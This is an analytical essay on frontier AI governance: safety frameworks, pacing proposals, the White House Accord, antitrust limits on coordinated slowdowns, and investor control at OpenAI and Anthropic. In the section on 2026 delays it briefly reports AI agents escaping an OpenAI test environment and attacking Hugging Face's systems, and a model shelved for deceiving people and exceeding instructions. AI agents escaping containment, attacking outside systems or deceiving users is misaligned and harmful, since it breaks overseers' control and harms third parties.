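After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they plan to do if a model acquires them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

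Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in twelve companies' frameworks but did not check whether the companies kept them. The wording still matters, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a vague promise. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and they usually leave the decision to senior executives. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

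Some promises also became weaker. In February 2025, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, xAI said in its framework only that it "may" do so. It had also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. This gives outsiders some leverage over promises that used to be purely voluntary, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage developers to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate. A million dollars is little to companies raising hundreds of billions, so the publicity would probably hurt them more than the fine.

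### Duties that depend on rivals

Several frameworks tie a company's duties to what its competitors do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

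Any one company can defend such a clause, because safeguards that barely reduce the total risk cost money for little benefit. But if several companies have one, standards can fall a long way without anyone breaking a promise. One company relaxes its safeguards, a second relaxes because the first did, and a third can then cite both as precedents.

Conditional promises can also support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing themselves because each knows that its rival will race if it does. This deterrence requires rivals to know what will trigger a response, so a clause under which a company "might" lower its safeguards is too vague to deter them.

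Anthropic made a bigger change on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments don't make sense for one company alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. It also has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July 8.

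PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic argues that responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member preferred the new system's flexibility to being bound by a commitment made in advance.

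However, a commitment is credible when the developer can't release itself from it, and Anthropic had always been able to do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its word. Others dispute what it had promised. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quoted an earlier explanation of such pledges, which mentioned delaying development "if needed" but didn't specify whether that applied when rivals kept going. Anthropic did explain the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind.

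Gan's three-lab model gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one lab slows to the coordinated pace by itself, its rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. However, the model leaves out the harm Anthropic emphasizes, that a careful developer who falls behind may lose influence and access to the most advanced models for safety research. Outsiders cannot easily judge how large that loss would be, and Anthropic profits from the conclusion that pausing alone could be harmful.

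### Promises and delays in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training, slowed its wider development and temporarily stopped work on its next Astra model.

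The same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. These tools would make a slowdown possible, but the letter didn't commit any company to one.

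On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call the same day, which required no sacrifice from either. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but evaluators only observe a company's work. Slowing down, the step that would require sacrifice, still depended on Anthropic's rivals.

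Later that month, OpenAI gave up something more tangible, the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the model because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. This shows that a developer will sometimes give up revenue when a model behaves badly. But an agent that deceives people or exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so the decision may have been good business. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

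On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, mostly reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, describes "four layers of controls and audits". Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an independent auditor and has a committee of independent board members oversee the whole system. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance.

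Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* finds nothing in the Accord that legally compels the signatories or changes their commercial incentives. It was written by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government's foreign investment committee. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official also objects that the Accord describes the four layers as something the companies "believe" each of them "should" implement. The signatories also state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is closer to a promise. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, they named no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose how it is examined.

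Refusing to sign carried no obvious penalty either. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Anthropic announced its own delays on November 30, which The Straits Times describes in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period during which it won't use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

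| Step | Cost to the company | Who can check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Staff time and the risk of embarrassing findings | The evaluators | They can report it |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Delayed sales | Anyone can see that the model isn't on sale, but not how it did in the tests | Nothing, as OpenAI had made no specific promise |
| White House Accord | Audits and directors' time | An auditor the company chooses | No legal penalty |
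| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks before its next large training run | Mainly Anthropic | No penalty for starting early, but possible liability for misleading investors |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks without its best model for capability research | Anthropic, and evaluators with enough access | No fixed penalty |

Amodei, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The company also decides for itself when the work is good enough to resume, and it kept releasing products on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first pacing essay, and two more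 models followed on November 9.

The same newsletter also reports the best evidence that the delay is real. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. It also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences, so the claim is more credible there than it would be in a blog post.

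Some critics think the length of the delay doesn't matter. Reed Albergotti of Semafor describes a debate in which the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira argued that Anthropic's existence makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build advanced AI. His opponent, Rob Miles, defended the company's ability to handle safety but still thought it would be better if nobody were working towards superintelligence. Someone who takes that view would think a six-week delay only postpones the disaster.

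In Gan's model, better auditing has limits even if every company cooperates, because labs speed up when they devote a larger share of their computing power to safety. When Gan applies the model to the Accord's audits, raising that share from 5% to 10% at every lab lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 67.5%.

### Why a company might want a speed limit

In the second essay, Amodei outlines five elements of a law for frontier developers: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better ones, and it is "full" when a model builds its successor without human involvement. A company can adopt the first three elements on its own with a modest sacrifice, but slowing down on its own requires a much larger one.

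Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, and would let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic's own rule sets a 14-day wait. METR, the nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, reported in November that those models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If research slowed during the wait to the speed it would have without AI, a company would lose about 7 days of progress under a 14-day wait and 30 to 45 days under a 60-to-90-day wait. The actual losses would be smaller, since the company could keep using its older models.

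A developer can sincerely want a rule for everyone that it would refuse to follow alone. It can absorb a week's delay, but if it waited 90 days by itself for each of three generations of models, it could lose up to four and a half months, which might be its entire lead. If all its competitors had to wait as well, it would lose the same amount of time but keep its position. In the first essay, Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

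A law also removes the option Anthropic used in February, because a company can't rewrite a statute when it becomes inconvenient. But a purely American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, which limits how much time such a law could provide.

A developer also risks little by calling for a law that is unlikely to pass. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". The 14-day wait is better evidence of sincerity because Anthropic accepted it without requiring its rivals to do the same. But it is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose.

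### Do established companies gain from regulation?

Another explanation is that leading developers want rules because rules hurt smaller competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Axios, Sacks also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

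Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules for frontier models would let the largest developers write the regulations and shut others out, because only they can afford large legal teams, Freedom Bunker reports. He also objected that Amodei wrote pages about keeping AI under control but none about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

After years of covering companies, Albergotti believes Clark and Amodei are sincere. They may be, but sincere people can still propose rules that happen to suit their employer. Asking whom each rule would burden is more useful than judging their sincerity.

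The cost of audits and evaluators favours large companies, because it doesn't shrink much with the size of the business. If they cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a challenger with $500 million would spend 10%. Exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier would protect most start-ups, including those that only build products on other companies' models. The exemption wouldn't help a small company about to catch up with the leaders.

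A waiting period could instead reduce the leader's advantage. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law had the same scope, the leader would have to wait while a close competitor kept working, and the competitor could gain up to 45 days with each generation of models. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose this, because a rule that also delayed its followers would suit it much better. The charge of capture therefore depends heavily on how Congress writes the law.

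The White House Accord is more open to the charge than Amodei's proposal. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and suggested the government might later turn the four layers into law. If it did, six large companies would have drafted the rules for everyone else.

The capture theory also doesn't easily explain why a company would accept delays before any law existed. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has said that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His estimate is weak evidence on its own because he runs the company. Still, a company that wanted only the benefits of regulation could have lobbied for it without slowing down.

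### The antitrust obstacle

US competition law makes it risky for the leading companies to agree to slow down together, even if they all want to. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a restriction of output, in which competitors agree to produce less, or improve their products more slowly, than they would under competition. Customers then get fewer or worse products, as they would if the companies had fixed prices.

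The outcome of an antitrust case would depend largely on which of two tests the court applied. Under the first, some agreements are illegal in themselves, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, and good intentions are very unlikely to save them. Under the second, the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. This test is available when the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow capability development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The research promise is much easier to defend, but it leaves the companies free to race.

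The law covers agreements, so a company that slows down on its own doesn't break it. But independent action is hard to distinguish from an agreement when chief executives publicly say they would slow down if others did. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Whatever its merits, the case gives companies a reason to avoid public statements that would help them trust each other.

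Amodei anticipated the problem in a footnote to the first essay, where he suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". A waiver would let companies make a pacing agreement without fear of prosecution, but wouldn't by itself give them a reason to keep it. A waiver might also protect agreements that had little to do with safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

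With guidance, companies would know which kinds of cooperation the authorities don't intend to challenge, and could be more comfortable sharing test results or safety techniques. But guidance wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the September plaintiffs did. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research, though Holland & Knight considers that protection partial.

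Congress could go further by creating a safe harbour for approved pacing agreements, or it could limit the pace of development itself. If the law made every developer wait 60 days, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other, and a regulator could penalize any that didn't wait. A legal requirement is the only option that deals with both the antitrust problem and the temptation to break a voluntary promise.

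## Will investors accept limits on profit and control?

Frontier AI costs more than founders or charities have been able to pay, so developers sell shares, and most buyers want a return. A developer that puts safety ahead of profit therefore does so largely with investors' money. OpenAI and Anthropic both limited what investors could earn or control, and both then had to ask investors for much larger sums.

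### What investors can do

Investors have the most influence before they hand over money, when they can refuse to invest or insist that the company first change its charter, the legal document that sets out its purpose and who controls it. A start-up that needs $5 million can turn down an investor whose conditions it dislikes and try another. But very few investors can provide $20 billion, and a developer that needs a new funding round every year has to satisfy them each time.

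Once they have bought shares, investors can sue the directors, sell or, if their shares carry votes, vote. Selling takes no money out of the company, because someone else buys the shares. But it can lower the share price, which makes the next fundraising more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares.

Lawsuits give shareholders and the public little control over a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI and Anthropic both take this form under Delaware law. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that neither Delaware's legislature nor its courts have specified how much weight profit must get. If directors are informed and have no personal stake, a shareholder who challenges their decision has to show that no person of sound judgment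 would approve it. Even then, the directors of a company like OpenAI wouldn't have to pay damages. Directors also owe no duty to members of the public who would benefit from the company's mission, so outsiders have little chance of enforcing that mission in court.

In principle, investors will accept almost any limit if the shares are cheap enough. Suppose they expect a safety commitment to cut a company's future profits by 10%. If they pay 10% less per share, their participation condition still holds. The company bears the cost, because it has to sell about 11% more shares to raise the same amount. The harder problem is that a rival without the commitment can raise money more cheaply.

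### OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit board

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations soon proved too small for its plans. In 2019 its board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary.

The new structure limited investors' profit and control. It capped their returns at a multiple of their investment (100, according to lecture slides by the law professor Gadinis, 2026), and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, controlled the subsidiary and apparently had no duty to make a profit. OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

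Investors accepted these terms, and the terms held until the board made a decision that investors strongly opposed. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only moments before and had no vote to reverse it. Instead, it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. By November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that staff held valuable shares, so many of them also had money at stake.

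According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. But the board couldn't stop the researchers from leaving, and if they had left, much of their work would have continued at Microsoft without a nonprofit board to oversee it. On November 22, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. All but one of the other directors left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

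The episode shows that investors and employees can defeat a board that has full legal control. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board acted over safety. Concern about Altman's haste in releasing products apparently played a part, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives. A board that had publicly identified a specific danger might have kept the support of more employees.

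The cap lasted longer. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with no cap, in which the nonprofit would hold a significant stake but give up control. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped company. However, the nonprofit couldn't give up control without approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee it, and they insisted that it stay in charge. OpenAI completed a revised plan, which kept the nonprofit in control, in October 2025.

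| Holder | Stake after October 2025 | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Foundation (the former nonprofit)** | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value reaches a set level | Appoints every director and can remove them. Can veto changes to the public purpose, some major deals and decisions on safety and security |
| **Microsoft** | 27% | Votes with the other investors on removing directors |
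| **Other investors, current and former employees** | 47% | With Microsoft, can remove up to a third of directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote |

The investors' power to remove directors is weak because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. Microsoft also holds about 36% of the shares outside the Foundation, which is enough to block a removal by itself if votes are proportional to stakes.

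OpenAI dropped its profit cap because it needed new investors' money and the attorneys general who could have blocked the change allowed it. The nonprofit kept formal control because the attorneys general insisted. They also required the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. A committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI didn't volunteer for these terms, and the attorneys general could impose them only because it began as a nonprofit.

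Investors who wanted the cap removed were still willing to fund a company they didn't control. They may care more about how much they can earn than about who appoints the directors, or they may expect the directors not to interfere. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, leans towards the second explanation. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says that Altman selected the current board and that it probably won't do "anything crazy" in the near term. He also wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to reopen the 2025 terms if they got in the way of a public share sale.

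Removing the cap also gave investors more to gain from speed. They now share in profits above the old limit, which would previously have been worth nothing to them, so they have more reason to favour a gamble that might bring in trillions.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter know of only one other company that gave self-appointed directors the power to overrule investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Seven US states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Unilever then gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently,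 against the board's wishes.

Critics usually worry that directors with a social mission will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter add that directors who answer to nobody may go too far, hurting both the investors and their own cause. They count OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman as a second example, since several of its more safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Their theory is based on three companies, including an ice cream maker, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, the theory helps explain why Anthropic gave investors a way out.

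### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up their own company as a public benefit corporation. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped design the trust, describes how it would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

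Stockholders could change these arrangements with the trustees' consent, or without it if a large enough supermajority agreed. Morley and colleagues call the second route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required share of votes rises over time, but the company had not disclosed it when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. They call the provision a "kill switch" and expect that trustees would usually back down before investors used it. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really in danger, partly because the public or the government might react badly.

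By early 2026 the trust's appointees held four of the seven board seats, but some decisions could require either five votes or the agreement of a particular director whom investors had chosen. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, the trust also had no veto over individual safety decisions. TIME reports that after Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't.

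### Who controls Anthropic now

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. By then it had divided its shares into five classes, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| **F** | The seven co-founders, through a company | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
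| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| **E** | Other employees | None | Limited matters |
| **N** | Mainly business partners | Yes | None on general matters |

The co-founders decide by majority how to use their single Class F share, so four people can outvote all public investors combined. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have "zero voice". They do have votes, but on general matters those votes can't override the founders' decision.

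The founders also limit the trust. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That power, which the 2023 design gave to stockholders as a group, now depends mainly on people who work at the company.

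This protects Anthropic's safety policies from public investors who want faster growth, but not from the founders. At the offering price of $83, Dario Amodei's roughly 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and his co-founders held similar amounts. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens but doesn't remove their financial motive. The trustees have no such motive, but they can't take control without at least one more vote on the board.

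The founders' control will eventually end. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider couldn't replace the whole board at a single meeting.

In its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its structure might produce choices that are bad for it financially, even over the long run, and that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities. It also warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks to society, and that it couldn't promise to achieve its public purpose. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to argue later that the company misled them about its priorities.

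Investors bought the shares anyway. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some might discount the stock because of the company's legal form. Some may have, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had a conventional structure. The offering shows that investors will invest enormous sums without getting control, but not how much profit they would give up, because they could reasonably have expected the sacrifices to be small. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic intends to slow down substantially only if the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research.

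Investors in other companies have tolerated public benefit corporation status when it cost them little. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* mentions three publicly traded public benefit corporations, including the eyewear company Warby Parker, but all are far smaller than Anthropic. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the outlet that the real test would come when pursuing the public benefit became costly.

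Anthropic's spending commitments may restrict it more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz reports that in mid-2026 it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it didn't immediately need investors. But he estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power. It has promised to pay Google and Amazon a combined $221 billion regardless of how much of their capacity it uses. Both companies own shares without general voting rights, so they can't vote to make Anthropic move faster, but Anthropic has to keep its revenue growing anyway to meet its commitments.

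### The share price after the pacing essay

Anthropic's listing made it possible to see how shareholders react when the company slows down. Amodei's second pacing essay, published on November 30, eleven days after trading began, announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day waiting period. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that the shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading. Investors might have sold if they thought the delay would badly damage the company.

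However, other things could explain the rise. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that track them to buy shares. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus in October, so investors who cared about it had already had a month to take it into account.

The essay also asked Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer, which would benefit shareholders by making rivals less likely to overtake Anthropic because of its caution. A rise could therefore mean that investors welcomed the proposed law, even if they disliked the company's own delay.

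The shares were also volatile. An 8% rise to $98.85 implies that they closed at about $91.50 on the last trading day before the essay. They had fallen below $83 the week before, so they had already risen by more than 10% within days without any announcement on pacing. A better test would look at many such announcements and compare each company's share price movement with those of similar companies on the same day.

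Anthropic was still private when Amodei published his first essay in September, so there was no share price from which to judge investors' reaction. Outlook India found no evidence at the time that the essay had damaged investors' confidence.

### Can a cautious company restrain its rivals?

Even if investors let one developer put safety first, its rivals may not follow. The economist Joshua Gans examines this problem with a theoretical model in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), and concludes that socially minded governance cannot control AGI.

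Gans assumes that the dangers of AGI are real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some funders will pay for them even if they could earn more elsewhere. These assumptions favour the cautious company. In this scenario, the funders set up a socially minded organisation, which competes with profit-seeking firms that can release unrestricted products.

The organisation fails because, once both kinds of product exist, it could keep people from using the unrestricted product only by winning over that product's customers, and Gans finds that this would be prohibitively expensive. Profit-seeking firms can foresee this, so the organisation's existence doesn't deter them from developing unrestricted AGI. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, Gans made the stronger claim that such an organisation has "neither the incentive nor ability"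 to limit the use of unrestricted products.

An invented example shows how the cost could arise. Suppose a profit-seeking firm sells an unrestricted product that users value at $10 a month, and a safe developer sells one they value at $7. Each product costs $2 a month per user to run. After paying for development, the profit-seeking firm can cut its price to $2 and still cover its running costs, which leaves each user $8 a month better off. To match that, the safe developer would have to give its product away and pay each user $1 a month. It would lose $3 a month per user, or $36 billion a year on a billion users, for as long as its rival was willing to sell at $2.

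Fried and Reiter reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They expect companies without a mission to "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that companies with a mission give up.

The easiest assumption for a critic to reject is that rivals remain unrestricted. In the example, a law or insurance requirement that added $3 a month to the cost of the unrestricted product would close the gap. On this view, Gans's result supports regulation, and a cautious company such as Anthropic, which both lobbies for regulation and competes for users, could do more good through the lobbying.

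The example also assumes that users prefer the unrestricted product. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer anything may, but a business that has to pay for a chatbot's mistakes may prefer the safer one, as in Tsoy's model. Customer demand for safety would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because the harm would mostly fall on people who aren't customers.

Gans's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because a company that can't minimize the harm from its rivals' products might still reduce it. In Gans's three-lab model, for instance, a lab that slows down alone makes a catastrophe considerably less likely.

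### Investors who own a bit of everything

Many large investors may have a selfish reason to favour restraint. Pension funds and index funds, for example, own shares in thousands of companies. If one developer caused a catastrophe, they could lose far more on their other holdings than they would ever make from that developer. Their incentives would then differ from those of the ordinary investors in Gans's model and the history of OpenAI, who want a company to make as much money as possible.

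Suppose a fund has 3% of its money in an AI developer. If the developer races, its shares will be worth 20% more, which adds 0.6% to the value of the fund. But racing also raises the chance of a disaster that would destroy 80% of the fund's value. The fund is better off if the developer holds back whenever racing adds more than about 0.75 percentage points to that chance. An investor with everything in the developer, who would lose it all in a disaster, would prefer racing until the added risk reached about 17 points. (These numbers are invented too.)

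The argument is stronger for a fund that also owns the developer's competitors. A shareholder with equal stakes in all three of Gan's labs doesn't care which one wins the commercial prize, and bears the losses at all of them. That shareholder would want the much slower pace that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, but a fund that tried to arrange a joint slowdown could face the same antitrust problems as the labs.

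But diversified investors also share in the benefits of faster AI progress. If it made the example fund's other holdings 1% more valuable, the fund would accept up to about 1.9 points of added risk, more than twice as much as before. Whether a diversified investor wants restraint therefore depends on how it weighs a probable boost to the whole economy against a small chance of ruin.

Extinction risk is especially hard for markets to price. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically. An investor who correctly predicted the disaster couldn't profit from being right. Fund managers also compete on returns, so a manager who sold AI shares too early could lose clients long before anyone knew whether the concern was justified.

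Any fund that wanted a slowdown would have trouble getting one. It would pay the full cost of campaigning for it but share the benefit with every other investor. At Anthropic it couldn't outvote the founders, and at OpenAI it couldn't choose the directors.

There is little evidence that diversified shareholders have tried to slow a frontier developer. The nearest example is about children's safety at Meta. Shareholder activists raised the issue at annual meetings for years while the company pushed back, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. The activists had identified a risk that turned out to be expensive, but they couldn't make the company deal with it in time.

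When states sold Unilever shares from their pension funds, they showed that large, diversified investors sometimes act for reasons other than returns, but they were punishing Unilever because its subsidiary had put a social mission first. Index funds had to buy Anthropic shares on November 30 because MSCI had added the company to a list, regardless of what the funds' managers thought about the risks of AI.

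## Can governments make promises that firms and investors can rely on?

Investors who read a company's charter before buying its shares still face the risk that a government will change the law afterwards. A host state that wants AI investment has good reason to promise moderate taxes, stable rules and respect for property. Once companies have built the data centres and trained the models, the state may do better by breaking that promise. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem because the best policy to announce differs from the best policy to carry out later.

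### The obsolescing bargain

A government can worsen a firm's terms once the firm has invested, a problem best known as the "obsolescing bargain", the name the economist Raymond Vernon gave it in 1971. A mining company that hasn't yet invested can go to another country, so it gets good terms. Once it has built a mine, it can't move it, so the government can demand more. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, report that 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up their businesses between 1960 and 1976. These firms made up only 4.4% of the foreign-owned business in those countries by book value. Rich democracies also change terms. Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, raising it from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

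Suppose an investor can pay 100 for an asset that will be worth 150, and the state promises not to take any of it. An investor who expects the state to take 60 anyway, leaving 90, won't invest, and the state will get nothing. But if taking the 60 would cost the state 80 in future investment, keeping the promise is in the state's own interest, and the investor doesn't need to trust it. If the state could instead take 600 and still lose only 80, it would gain by breaking the promise.

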